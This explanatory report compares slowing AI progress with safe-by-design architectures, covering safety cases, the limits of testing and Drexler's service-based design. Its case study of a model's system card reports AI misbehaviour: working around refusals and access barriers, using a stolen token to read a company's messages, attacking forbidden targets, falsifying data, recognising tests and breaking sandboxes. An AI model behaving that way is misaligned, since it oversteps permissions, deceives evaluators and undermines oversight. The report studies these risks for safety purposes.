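# Slowing AI progress or building AI that is safe by design

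## Two routes to safer AI and the terms for comparing them

AI safety is the field concerned with preventing harm from artificial intelligence, whether from misuse, malfunctions, or the effects of wide use on society. Much of the field's work deals with frontier models, which are models at or near the highest general capability reached so far. There are two broad ways to make such models less dangerous. Capability control limits how fast or how far developers increase AI's capabilities, which leaves time to anticipate risks and prepare safeguards. Safety by design means choosing a structure that rules out or limits particular kinds of harm, even if the resulting system can do less than one large general-purpose model.

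### How a frontier model gets its behaviour

Conventional software follows instructions its programmers wrote. A payroll program deducts a tax because of a line of code that an auditor can find. No such line exists for most of what a frontier model does. The model is a neural network, made of many layers of simple processing units joined by connections, each with a numerical strength called a weight. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis by more than 100 experts, describes how developers arrive at the weights.

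The first and usually largest stage is pretraining. Developers gather and clean a huge body of text, images or audio, and run billions or trillions of examples through the network. A language model typically learns to predict the next piece of a text. When the prediction is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The number of arithmetic operations it requires, called training compute, is a common measure of a model's size.

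Developers then refine the model through further training, called post-training. They may train it on a narrower set of good examples. They may also use reinforcement learning, which strengthens behavior that earns a reward. The reward comes either from human ratings or from an automatic check, such as whether code runs correctly. Finally, they build the model into a system with a chat window, web access and perhaps a filter that blocks harmful requests. The difference between model and system matters because some safety measures are in the model's weights and others are in the software around it.

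Developers choose the data, the objective and the rewards, and the training procedure finds weights that score well, so nobody writes the model's behaviour directly. The early layers of an image network may learn to detect edges and the deeper ones faces, though nobody specified an edge detector. This indirect process makes safety hard to establish. If human raters reward answers that seem right to them, a true answer and a convincing false one can earn the same reward. To find out how the model will behave, a developer has to test it or inspect an enormous set of weights whose workings, according to Bengio and colleagues, remain poorly understood. They also report that pre-release test results do not reliably predict real-world risk, and that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use.

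### Two rates

AI capabilities and the ability to understand and safeguard AI systems grow at different rates. Bengio and colleagues call the policy side of this mismatch an "evidence dilemma." Capabilities change quickly but evidence about their effects arrives slowly, so acting early may entrench ineffective measures, while acting late may leave society exposed. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, a leading AI company, wrote in 2026 that early policy measures were at least a year out of step with AI's progress.

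Let C be the level of capability that developers have reached, and S the highest level at which they can adequately understand and safeguard a system. If C rises by *c* a year and S by *s* a year, the gap C − S changes by *c* − *s* a year. Suppose the gap is 8 points, with *c* = 10 and *s* = 6. After two years, the gap will be 16. Slowing capability growth to 6 would instead hold the gap at 8, slowing it to 4 would close the gap in four years, and stopping it would close the gap in sixteen months. Pacing, which slows the growth of capabilities without stopping it, therefore helps only to the extent that it makes *c* smaller than *s* or delays the harm in the meantime.

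The numbers are invented, and nobody has a common unit for C and S. The two rates are also linked. Safety researchers study the most capable models and use them as tools, so lowering *c* may also lower *s*. A pause can produce an overhang, a stock of unused hardware or ideas that causes a jump in capabilities when the pause ends. And *c* may rise if AI systems do more of the work of building their successors (recursive self-improvement).

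Safety by design does not change *c*. It changes what has to be understood. If a developer can put a component that nobody fully understands behind a barrier that people do understand, then S depends on the barrier. The main practical objection is that such designs take time to develop. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind observe that some approaches could offer stronger theoretical guarantees but may not be ready in time. They consider it plausible that very powerful systems will exist by 2030, so they favour methods that fit today's training process and that a company can apply at short notice. Their plan assumes that capabilities will not leap far ahead of gradual increases in inputs such as computing power, but it does not assume any limit on how fast progress runs in calendar time. Someone who doubts that assumption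 about capabilities, or who thinks the quick methods are too weak, has a reason to want slower progress as well as better designs.

### An older meaning of "capability control"

In earlier writing, the phrase usually means something else. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked how the builders of a machine far more intelligent than people could keep it from doing harm. He sorted the answers into two groups. Capability control limits what the machine can do so that it cannot pose a threat "whatever its motivations might be", as John Danaher's *Bostrom on Superintelligence 6* (2014) puts it. Motivation selection tries to give the machine harmless or benevolent aims.

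*Superintelligence 13*, Katja Grace's reading-group guide to the same chapter, lists the capability control methods. Boxing limits the machine's contact with the outside world, and stunting restricts its abilities or its information. Incentive methods arrange its surroundings so that it benefits from cooperating. Tripwires are hidden tests that trigger a shutdown. All of these apply to a particular system that somebody has built or is about to build. In this report, capability control applies to development, meaning how large the next training run is, when it starts, and whether it happens at all. Several of the 2014 methods would now count as safety by design, since boxing a model is a decision about structure.

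Grace's guide also explains why the two meanings are closely related. A confined machine does not stop a less careful developer from building an unconfined one, so confinement, like slower research, mostly gives people time to look for a better solution. The guide says this view may be too pessimistic, because a confined machine might still be useful enough to help reach a more stable situation.

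### Structures that people can check

A monolithic general-purpose system is one large trained model that handles many kinds of task. Its designers did not specify its inner workings. A modular architecture consists of separate parts with limited functions and defined connections, so people can check or remove each part.

Engineers in other fields face the same choice. A builder can join two metal panels with glue or bolts. Glue spreads the load along the whole joint and adds almost no weight, but an inspector has trouble telling a sound bond from a weak one without pulling it apart. Bolts are heavier and their holes weaken the panels, but the inspector can test every bolt with a wrench and replace the bad ones.

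Modularity helps when the connections between modules are few and each one restricts what can pass through it. *Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow's work on industrial accidents, which ties the risk of catastrophic failure to a system's complexity and to how tightly its parts depend on one another. Ten sound modules with a hundred poorly understood connections could therefore be worse than one module.

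Assurance is justified confidence, based on evidence and argument, that a system has a stated property. It comes in degrees, and the strongest is a guarantee, which is a proof or proven bound that the property holds under stated assumptions. One example is certified robustness, a proof that a network's output will not change if its input changes by less than some small amount. This guarantee is narrow, because the original output may be wrong. In 2024, Wasil and colleagues could point to few formal guarantees of safety properties for frontier systems.

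Most assurance therefore takes the form of a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Shah and colleagues describe two kinds for misuse. An inability case rests on test results indicating that the system lacks the capability to do the harm. A red-teamed case allows for that capability and rests on the efforts of testers who tried to get past the safeguards. An inability case is much simpler to make, but it no longer holds once the system gains the capability. Capability control, among other things, keeps inability cases valid for longer.

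Wasil and colleagues want AI developers to bear the burden of proof in a safety case, as the builders of nuclear reactors do. Designers of American reactors must show that core damage is expected less than once in 10,000 years. Purely as an illustration, Wasil and colleagues suggest a threshold of 1 in 100,000 for AI systems escaping human control. A reactor engineer can calculate such a figure from the failure rates of pumps and valves. Nobody has an equivalent list of parts for a monolithic model, so it is hard to see how a developer would arrive at a number that small. Wasil and colleagues accept evidence from a model's behaviour, its internals and how its developers built it, and they place safe-by-design systems in the last category.

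### The safety tax and the Pareto frontier

The safety tax is the capability, money or time that a developer gives up by choosing the safer of two designs. Suppose a small firm wants software to pay its invoices. Design A gives one large model access to the bank account. It handles 95 invoices in 100 without help, but nobody can state a limit on what it might pay out by mistake or if a fraudster tricks it. In design B, the model only reads invoices and proposes payments. A separate program, short enough for a person to check line by line, releases money only to accounts on an approved list, up to €5,000 a day. Design B handles 80 invoices in 100 and leaves the rest to a clerk.

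One design dominates another if it is at least as good on both performance and safety and better on one of them. The Pareto frontier is the set of designs that no other available design dominates. A handles more invoices and B has the lower proven loss, so neither dominates and both are on the frontier. Moving along the frontier from A to B means handling 15 fewer invoices in every 100, and that loss of performance is the safety tax. Now suppose engineers improve B until it handles 90 invoices in every 100 under the same daily cap. The improved version dominates the old one, which drops off the frontier, and the tax shrinks to 5. Better research on designs like B therefore pushes the frontier outward. Researchers have measured safety taxes for some real designs.

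The size of the tax affects whether developers will use a safe design. Wasil and colleagues hope for a safe-by-design method that needs no more resources or time than current deep learning, the family of techniques behind today's models, but think it more realistic that the method would need more. In that case, they write, governments may have to intervene so that developers use only safe-by-design methods for models above a certain level of capability. A competitive market would otherwise favour design A, so a safe design with a high tax may need some form of capability control to protect it from competition.

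### Differential technological development

Differential technological development, which Bostrom proposed in *Existential Risks* (2002), combines the two routes. It means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of others. Bostrom argued that the world probably cannot prevent a feasible technology with large commercial potential, because someone will violate a ban, and for some technologies a single violation could be fatal. But people can influence how fast technologies arrive and sometimes their order. Under his approach, vaccines should come before biological weapons, and defences against self-replicating nanomachines before the machines.

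The principle does not by itself recommend slower AI. In the same passage, Bostrom called it desirable to get superintelligence early, because humanity will have to face its dangers eventually and it could help with other threats, such as nanotechnology. What the principle recommends depends on which technologies are judged dangerous and which protective, and AI could plausibly be either.

*Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) restated the idea for research funders and regulators. It proposes delaying or halting technologies that increase risk and advancing three kinds that reduce it. Anders Sandberg, who co-wrote the paper, gives examples in a chapter with the same title. Safety technologies, such as carbon capture at a power station, modify the risky technology itself. Defensive technologies, such as seat belts, reduce the harm without changing the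 basic technology. Substitutes, such as clean energy in place of fossil fuel, deliver the same benefit with less risk. A modular system that does a monolithic model's job would be a substitute, while a filter around a finished model is closer to a defensive technology. Sandberg also repeats a maxim from security engineering, that security should be "built in, not bolt-on". He illustrates it with the coded locks that the United States added to its nuclear weapons from the 1960s. The military resented the locks and may have set the codes to all zeros.

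The approach works only if someone can foresee a technology's effects and shift its timing. Sandbrink and colleagues find both possible in some cases. Sandberg warns that foresight is hardest for general-purpose technologies, such as general-purpose AI, because their uses are many and mixed. On timing, his survey of historical bans suggests that they tend to work when the technology needs large, expensive and visible facilities, when few people want it, or when a single authority decides. Frontier AI training meets the first condition fairly well but the other two badly.

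For these reasons Sandberg leans towards speeding up protective technology. Restraint fails as soon as one developer misjudges the danger and goes ahead, whereas a useful safety project needs only one willing funder. But this advantage applies only to inventing safer technology. A finished safe design does not stop a rival from running the unsafe one, and a higher safety tax gives the rival more reason to do so.

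### Three questions for every case

A trained model, a design proposal and a pause are very different, but they can be compared by what each assures, what assumptions that assurance depends on, and what must be given up to get it.

Design B assures that the firm loses at most €5,000 a day to wrong payments, if the short program contains no error and the model has no other way into the account. In return, the firm gives up 15 invoices in every 100 and a clerk's time. A company's promise to train no larger model for a year assures a ceiling on that company's capabilities, if it keeps its word and no cheaper method raises capability without a larger model. The danger to the world falls only if rivals also don't take the company's place. The pause also forgoes a year of whatever good the larger model would have done, and the company loses ground. The promise assures nothing about the behaviour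 of the models the company already runs.

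## What testing could and could not show about GPT-6 Astra

A common argument for safety by design is that monolithic general-purpose systems offer no safety guarantee. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, is a good case for examining that argument because OpenAI tested the model at length and published much of the evidence. Most of the published evidence is in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety document that also reports findings from several outside evaluators.

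Astra is a single trained model that writes software, browses the web, answers medical questions and does office work. OpenAI trained it on diverse data and then used reinforcement learning to make it reason at length before it answers. Customers get the model inside a larger system with separate filters and monitors, but the model handles most of what the product does.

The Preparedness Framework is OpenAI's policy for matching safeguards to dangerous capabilities. In August 2026, OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the framework's Critical level in cybersecurity. By Astra's release, OpenAI had concluded that it was the company's first model to reach that level. OpenAI rates Astra one level lower, at High, for biology and chemistry, and below High for AI self-improvement.

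Before the release, OpenAI announced that only a group of testers could use the most advanced cybersecurity functions at first. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), the rest of the model went first to a limited set of organisations, with paying ChatGPT customers and outside developers to follow within days.

### What Astra is able to do

OpenAI can no longer argue that Astra is safe because it lacks the ability to carry out serious cyberattacks. The company's experts gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and told it to find a way in, but gave it no ideas and did not steer its research. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on a version that lacked some of the usual protections, and 12 hours later it had adapted the attack to the official release. It also broke into the core of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

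Irregular, an outside security laboratory, gave Astra 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86 of them, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34. But Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The two sets of results both show a large increase in capability but differ on how far it extends.

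For biology, OpenAI still relies partly on Astra being unable to help experts create new threats. Astra passed three of the four thresholds that indicate it could help a novice with known threats, so OpenAI applies safeguards. It passed none of the four thresholds for helping an expert create a new threat. One of those four tests involves predicting how well variants of a virus shell will package, and Astra scored 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600. OpenAI set that threshold provisionally, using expert guidance. It also warns that its tests give only a lower bound on capability, since better prompting or further training could bring out more. A score just under a provisional threshold is therefore fairly weak evidence that Astra lacks the ability.

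Scores can also overstate a model's ability. Astra got full marks on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into attacks. In one task it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, recalled a different published flaw, and succeeded with that. OpenAI thinks exposure to old flaws during training may have inflated the result. On a separate set of newer flaws, Astra still did much better than Sol.

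### What Astra tends to do

Because Astra can do serious damage, its safety depends heavily on whether it stays within its instructions. OpenAI compared it with Sol in situations designed to lead a model to exceed its instructions.

| Behaviour tested | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to get round a refusal by an automated safety reviewer | 5% | 0% |
| Worked around a warning or access barrier | 64% | 19% |
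| Attacked a forbidden server during a very hard hacking task | 55.4% | 0% |
| Caused an unintended outcome in simulated office work, under the default rules on asking for approval | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Received a serious flag in simulated coding work | 0.135% | 0.063% |

The last row comes from the largest test. OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to Codex, its coding agent. It kept each conversation up to the final turn and had both models produce a new ending, while another language model simulated the tools. An automated monitor graded the endings from 0 to 4. Grade 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking.

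Astra received 34 flags at grade 3 or above, and Sol received 73. Neither received a 4. In one flagged case, a user asked Astra to look into duplicate notifications, and Astra took a secret token from a running service and used it to read the company's Slack messages. Astra searched for passwords and similar credentials more often than Sol did, although most other categories improved.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, placed Astra in simulated hacking challenges where internet access seemed to be on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra took malicious actions against targets outside the challenge, such as trying to get harmful code into open-source projects. After AISI changed the instructions to rule out internet access more explicitly, Astra did this in 2 of 500 runs. AISI also tested whether Astra would sabotage AI safety research without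 prompting and found no instance of it.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave Astra a simulated research task on the welfare of AI models. Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%), while Sol had done so in 36 of 100 (36%). Astra falsified nothing in a further 20,000 control runs, in which the prompts explained the harm inaccurate data would do.

OpenAI and its partners also measured how well Astra resists manipulation. Gray Swan, a testing company, hid malicious instructions in material the model had to read during a task. An attacker had an estimated 8.5% chance of success within 15 attempts against Astra, down from 27.0% against Sol. Four private firms searched for jailbreaks, which are prompts that defeat a model's safety training, and found none that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. OpenAI nevertheless considers it likely that some widely reusable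 jailbreaks exist for any model built with deep learning, and it aims to make them hard to find.

OpenAI concluded that Astra is better aligned than Sol, meaning that it follows its developers' and users' intentions more closely, and that the safeguards were sufficient for public release. The evidence for the comparison is good because the same pattern appears across very different tests, including some that OpenAI built after training had finished. But the comparison does not show whether Astra's own failure rate is low enough. Six days after the release, OpenAI revised its system card to stress that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings. Apollo did not regard Astra's low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence about its alignment either way, because Astra so often mentioned in its reasoning that it might be in a test and because the testing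 period was short.

### How much a run of successes proves

Suppose a model fails in each run with probability *p*, and that the runs are independent. The chance that it gets through *n* runs without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect record, a tester sets this chance at 5% and solves for *p*. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the answer for large *n* is

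*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

Apollo's 20,000 clean control runs give a 95% upper bound on the failure rate of 3/20,000, or about 1 in 6,700. The true rate may be far lower, but the runs alone cannot establish that. A bound of one in a million would require about 3 million clean runs. If a single run failed, the tester would need about 4.7 million runs in total for the same bound.

Those numbers are large but feasible. Three million runs is about 55 times the size of OpenAI's coding simulation, and most of the work can be automated. Testing for rarer harms is much harder, because a one-in-a-billion bound needs 3 billion runs. Even small failure rates matter when a model is heavily used. If people ran a model 10 million times a day, a failure rate of one in a million would mean ten failures a day.

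The harder problem is that the calculation applies to real use only if the test runs resemble real use. OpenAI's test with the forbidden server and AISI's simulation both gave Astra a very hard hacking task and a tempting way to go beyond it. Astra never overstepped in OpenAI's test, but it did in 12% of runs in AISI's. The upper bound that the 3/*n* rule gives for OpenAI's result would have been far too low for AISI's setting.

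A random sample of prompts can estimate how often ordinary users will run into a failure, but not how likely an attacker is to succeed, because an attacker keeps trying until something works. In OpenAI's tests, Astra resisted hidden malicious instructions 99.79% of the time. If each attempt had an independent 0.21% chance of success, an attacker who made 1,000 attempts would have an 88% chance of succeeding at least once.

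Test results are even weaker evidence about real use when a model recognises tests. In OpenAI's coding simulation, Astra's reasoning mentioned the possibility of a test in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original conversations. In Apollo's tests, the figure was 50.6% at the highest reasoning setting. If a model recognises half of its tests and behaves well whenever it does, only 10,000 of 20,000 clean runs are evidence about real use, and the bound doubles to 3 in 10,000. If it recognises every test that contains a real temptation, the clean runs provide almost no evidence about how it behaves when tempted outside a test. Testers cannot reliably correct for this by measuring how often a model mentions tests, because it may respond to signs of a test without mentioning them.

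To check for this effect, OpenAI removed the coding tasks in which either model had mentioned a test. Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This supports the comparison between the two models, but it does not rule out that they recognized some tests without saying so.

The same uncertainty applies to bad results. Astra often reasoned that AISI's environment might be simulated, so it may have attacked targets because it treated them as unreal. AISI is also cautious about that explanation, because in earlier security incidents other developers' models had wrongly described real environments as simulated before they went beyond what they were permitted to do.

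### Understanding a system as well as testing it

Aircraft engineers usually aim to limit catastrophic failures of an airliner's systems to about one per billion flight hours. By the same 3/*n* rule, showing this through testing alone would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or more than 340,000 years of flying for one aircraft. Manufacturers, like reactor designers, instead start from knowledge of how each part works and fails, and use tests to check that knowledge.

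Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, two specialists in critical computer systems, apply this reasoning to AI in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024). They argue that traditional assurance requires near-complete understanding of how critical components behave, which they consider infeasible for machine learning. A good test record does not make up for this, because it gives no reason to expect the same behaviour in untested conditions. They advise developers to trust the learned component as little as possible and to surround it with simpler guards, some of which engineers can build and check by conventional means.

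They also identify the weak point of this advice. A guard that has to interpret the world may need machine learning itself. A guard for a self-driving car, for example, has to recognise other vehicles. The filter that decides whether one of Astra's answers would help someone build a weapon is also a trained model, because that judgement can't be reduced to a short list of rules. The barriers that keep Astra off the internet during training, however, are conventional engineering.

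Even conventional guards need scrutiny when the system inside them is good at breaking software. OpenAI tested Astra against 22 pieces of software of a kind often used as the first layer of a sandbox, an enclosure that limits what a program can reach. Astra broke 10 of them, while Sol broke one. OpenAI notes that its real systems have further layers behind these. Still, the result means that making a guard simple adds little safety unless someone has checked it to a high standard.

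System safety is a branch of engineering that studies accidents as products of whole systems, including the operators, procedures and organisation as well as the machine. Its practitioners first settle what a system is for and where people will use it, then list the hazards and set constraints to prevent them. A general-purpose model has no settled use, so nobody can complete the list of hazards. This is why a critique of AI safety from within the discipline calls safe general-purpose AI "an oxymoron".

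AISI found that rewording the task cut Astra's out-of-bounds behaviour from 12% of runs to 0.4%, with no change to the model's weights. A safety rating for Astra would therefore mean little if it left out the model's instructions, tools and permissions.

But "oxymoron" is too strong if it means that a general-purpose model can have no safe use. A company could define one job for Astra, restrict its tools to that job and analyse the hazards of the resulting system. The critique does count against a blanket assurance of safety that covers whatever customers later do with the model. Astra's public release comes close to requiring such an assurance, because OpenAI cannot list its customers' uses in advance.

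### A theorem about all programs

Some people argue against guarantees on logical grounds. In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved that no single method can correctly determine, for every possible program, whether it has a given property of behaviour. This result, known as Rice's theorem, applies to any such property that some programs have and others lack.

A perfect checker would take any program and report whether it will ever do something harmful. For any harmless program *P*, we could write a program *Q* that runs *P* to the end and then does something harmful. *Q* does harm only if *P* eventually stops, so the checker's report on *Q* would reveal whether *P* stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can determine this for all programs, so a perfect checker cannot exist.

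Gabriel Melo and colleagues apply the theorem to AI in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025). They conclude that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary AI model satisfies a given standard of alignment. They argue that developers can still build provably aligned systems by combining operations from a finite set that people have proved to be aligned. They therefore recommend building alignment into the architecture rather than trying to impose it afterwards on a model of unknown structure. They also propose that every AI system be required to reach a final state after a finite number of steps.

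The theorem rules out only a checker that works for every program. A checker that may answer "don't know" can still be right whenever it gives a verdict, and a person can prove a property of one particular program, such as the short one that releases at most €5,000 a day to approved accounts. Its author can keep it simple so that a proof is possible. Formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check software, works on programs of this kind.

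Rice's theorem also applies less directly to Astra than people sometimes suppose. One pass through a network of fixed size always finishes, so in principle a tester could check every possible input of limited length. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 word pieces and an input of 1,000 pieces, there are about 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ inputs, which would take far too much computation to check. A proof that used some regularity in the network could avoid checking them one by one. The theorem applies more directly once an agent can write and run its own programs without a fixed limit on time or memory.

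The constructive half of the paper also has difficulties. Someone has to define "aligned" as a mathematical property, and that property has to still hold when the parts are combined. Reading private files and sending email can each be harmless, for example, but a system that does both can leak the files. Forcing a system to stop limits how long it can act, but the system can still do harm before it stops. Melo and colleagues give a good reason to choose structures that allow proofs, but they do not show that anyone can build something as capable as Astra that way.

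### What a developer can offer without a guarantee

AI companies mostly accept that they cannot prove their models safe. Anthropic calls a mathematical guarantee of an AI system's real-world safety "probably infeasible". It proposes a safety case instead, meaning a clear argument that others can check and that ideally establishes a bound on the probability of catastrophe. The definition of a safety case it adopts limits the safety claim to a given application and environment, which partly answers the system-safety critique.

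Hilton, Buhl and colleagues at AISI argue in *Safety Cases* that safety cases can help demonstrate safety to decision-makers, but they leave open questions about how to write them. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) set out to rethink the foundations of safety cases for frontier AI, drawing on the method's history in safety-critical industries.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, less than four weeks after Astra's release, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. The proposed guidelines cover technical safeguards, how staff run the training, and the investigation of model misbehavior. The timing matters because a model can do damage during training, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into the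 AI company Hugging Face in July.

OpenAI describes full safety cases as an aspiration. It doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings complexity that developers did not plan. This is close to Bloomfield and Rushby's objection. A safety case organises evidence and exposes gaps in it, but it cannot make up for what developers do not understand about the model.

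Much of the practical argument therefore rests on using several layers of protection. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) treats alignment as the main protection against misaligned behaviour and monitoring as an additional one. Other layers include filters, restrictions on who may use the riskiest functions, and barriers around the computers. During training, however, OpenAI relies heavily on sandboxes and other security because it cannot yet fully rely on alignment, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

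If three layers fail independently and each misses one attack in 100, together they miss only one in a million. But if one attack in 1,000 uses a trick that defeats all three, the combined miss rate is at least one in 1,000, however well each layer performs separately. OpenAI trains Astra's refusals on biology separately from the filters so that the two are less likely to fail together. To confirm a combined rate of one in a million, however, it would need either 3 million representative trials or a sound reason to believe that the layers fail independently, and finding such a reason again requires understanding. OpenAI also found that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol, which weakens one of the layers.

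Google DeepMind's plan gives a different reason for relying on evidence from today's models. Shah and colleagues assume that capability will keep roughly in step with inputs such as computing power. If so, the next model will be similar enough to the last for lessons to carry over. New kinds of failure should appear first in a mild form, and developers can correct their methods before failures become more harmful. Under this assumption, developers can reasonably proceed by trial and correction without a proof of safety, but only if they act on the warnings in time.

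Astra's results cast some doubt on this assumption. Astra could break ten sandbox components, up from one for Sol, and in August OpenAI concluded from a few days of test results that it could not rule out the Critical level. Neither fact refutes the assumption, which is about how general capability relates to inputs. A smooth rise in general ability can produce a sudden change in one skill when several steps of a hard task become reliable at about the same time, but that one skill may be what matters for safety.

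Test results could also become less informative even if capabilities improve gradually. In OpenAI's coding simulation, Astra mentioned tests more than three times as often as Sol did. If models keep getting better at recognising tests, each generation's good results will be weaker evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

### How much "no guarantee" establishes

Nobody has proved that Astra will avoid serious harm in general use, and none of the published tests puts a bound on its failure rate in such use. Better results on the same tests would not be enough to change this. A tester would also need reason to think the tests represent general use, or an explanation of how the model produces its behaviour.

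Testing Astra was still useful. It showed a real improvement over Sol, exposed faults that OpenAI could work on and led the company to restrict the most dangerous functions. The limits of testing do not mean that Astra is unsafe. Nor do they mean that a modular system would be guaranteed to be safe, since its designers would still have to prove it.

The lack of a guarantee matters more for some harms than for others. A firm that uses Astra to draft replies to customers can tolerate one error in every few thousand messages, since a person can correct it. The same error rate would be unacceptable if the error were helping someone attack a power grid, because an attacker can try many times and one success could be a disaster. In cases like that, test results like these are not enough to show that the model is safe, and a developer also has to limit what the model can reach or who can use it.

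Such limits can sometimes be guaranteed. If Astra were the model in the invoice example, the €5,000 cap would hold under the same conditions as before, whether or not Astra was well aligned. The cap would not cover Astra's other work. To extend the same protection to that work, engineers would have to divide it into tasks narrow enough that somebody could state and check a limit for each.

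## Comprehensive AI Services, a plan for many bounded systems

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, proposed dividing AI's work in roughly this way years before Astra existed. His *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) describes a future in which AI can perform any task at least as well as a person, but no single machine does everything. People would rely on a growing collection of services, each with its own job. He called this Comprehensive AI Services, or CAIS.

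Drexler wrote the report at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where Bostrom also worked. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had focused on the danger from agents, systems that choose actions in pursuit of a goal. A capable agent with an open-ended goal has reason to protect itself, gather resources and increase its own abilities, because these help with almost any goal. Drexler agrees that such an agent would be dangerous, but he argues that people can get the benefits of advanced AI without building one.

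### Bounded tasks

A service, in Drexler's sense, is a task that a system performs for a client, which may be a person or another program, within limits on scope, resources and time. In his main example, translation, the system receives a text in one language, returns a text in another, and is finished. A very good translator might need to know a lot of psychology, history and chemistry, but this knowledge gives it no reason to do anything else. If developers also train it to use less computation, they penalise any computation that does not improve the translation. Drexler therefore thinks that strong optimisation can constrain a system as well as make it more capable.

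This depends on what the developers measure. A system that gives advice, for example, might score well by telling clients what they like to hear. Drexler admits that competition could favour such systems, much as it favours news stories that attract attention whether or not they are true.

"Comprehensive" means the services together cover every task people want done. Drexler compares this to a company that can design, build and sell an aircraft, although no single employee could do all three. Specialists learn in parallel, and a chemist has little use for most of what an accountant knows.

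Even a large collection of intelligent services need not behave like one big agent. A theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gives some reason to suspect otherwise. It shows that anyone whose choices are consistent in certain ways acts as if maximising the expected value of some numerical score, called a utility function. But the theorem is about individuals, and a group of consistent individuals can be inconsistent. Suppose three services rank three designs. The first prefers A to B to C, the second B to C to A, and the third C to A to B. By majority vote, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. No score can produce that cycle, since A would have to score higher than itself.

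A system of services need not have a single goal, though it could if, for instance, every service worked towards the same profit target. Drexler accepts that there is no sharp line between agents and other systems, and that services that interact closely might start to behave like an agent without anyone intending it.

### Learning, doing and developing

We call a child intelligent because she learns quickly, and an expert intelligent because of what she can already do. In people, the ability to learn and the ability to perform go together. Drexler argues that this has misled writers on AI, because software can have one without the other. An expert who lost the ability to form new memories would still be an expert, and a released version of an AI system can likewise do its job without ever learning anything new. The system still improves through new versions. Self-driving cars, for example,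 send their data to a central development process, which trains a new version, tests it and distributes it to the whole fleet.

The separation makes assurance easier because customers use the same version that testers examined. A system that kept learning on the job could start to behave differently than it did in testing. However, a frozen system can still be unpredictable in conditions nobody tested, and its behaviour can still change from day to day if it keeps notes for itself.

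In Drexler's scheme, developing new services is itself a job for AI services. One system helps to establish what the client wants, another suggests a design, and others train the new service, test it and monitor it in use. Drexler locates general intelligence in this development process. A general system must be able to acquire new abilities, but one part of it can create an ability for another part to use.

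The same idea changes the usual picture of recursive self-improvement. If AI gradually automates human tasks, and AI research consists of human tasks, then AI will gradually automate AI research. This improvement takes place across a laboratory's tools and doesn't require any machine to rewrite itself. Drexler saw no obvious limit to its speed.

CAIS is therefore a plan for safety by design without capability control. Drexler expected developers to accept safety practices more readily if these did not slow them down. He would let basic research on algorithms run fast with little human guidance, but keep people closely involved in developing applications, where their guidance helps make the product useful. This division is less clear for current models, which can do damage during training.

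### Designing a clinic

Drexler sketches how a set of services could do engineering design. Suppose a town wants a four-storey clinic. One service interviews the town's officials and another turns their wishes into measurable requirements. Several services then propose designs, others simulate and criticise them, and the remaining designs go to people for a decision.

| Service | What it produces | What people can check |
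|---|---|---|
| Interviewer | A written brief | Whether the officials agree that it describes what they want |
| Specifier | Requirements for floor area, loads, cost and evacuation time | Whether each one follows from the brief or the building code |
| Proposers | Competing designs | Whether each design is complete enough to simulate |
| Simulators | Predicted stresses, energy use and evacuation times | Whether the same software gives correct results for existing buildings |
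| Critics | Lists of flaws | How many deliberately planted flaws they find |
| Presenter | A few options with their costs and risks | Whether it passes on every serious flaw the critics found |

The officials choose an option, and a licensed engineer signs off on it. After construction, sensors and staff complaints show where the predictions were wrong, and the development services use this to improve the next version of each component.

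The proposers need the most creativity and the least trust. A proposer can be as opaque as Astra if the later checks catch its mistakes. This is realistic for structural loads, because an engineer can verify a beam much more easily than she can invent a building. Catching mistakes is harder for qualities that nobody can calculate, such as whether frightened patients will find the entrance welcoming.

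Drug design has a larger gap of this kind. Services could propose molecules, predict which are toxic and look for errors in the predictions, but only trials in people would settle whether a drug is safe and works. Drexler discusses medical research because other writers had warned that a superintelligent agent told to cure cancer might steal resources or kidnap people to experiment on. He replies that nobody has to hand over cancer research as one task. It already consists of thousands of smaller tasks, and moving from one to the next often requires approval from funders, ethics committees or regulators. They would still have to approve an experiment that an AI service proposed.

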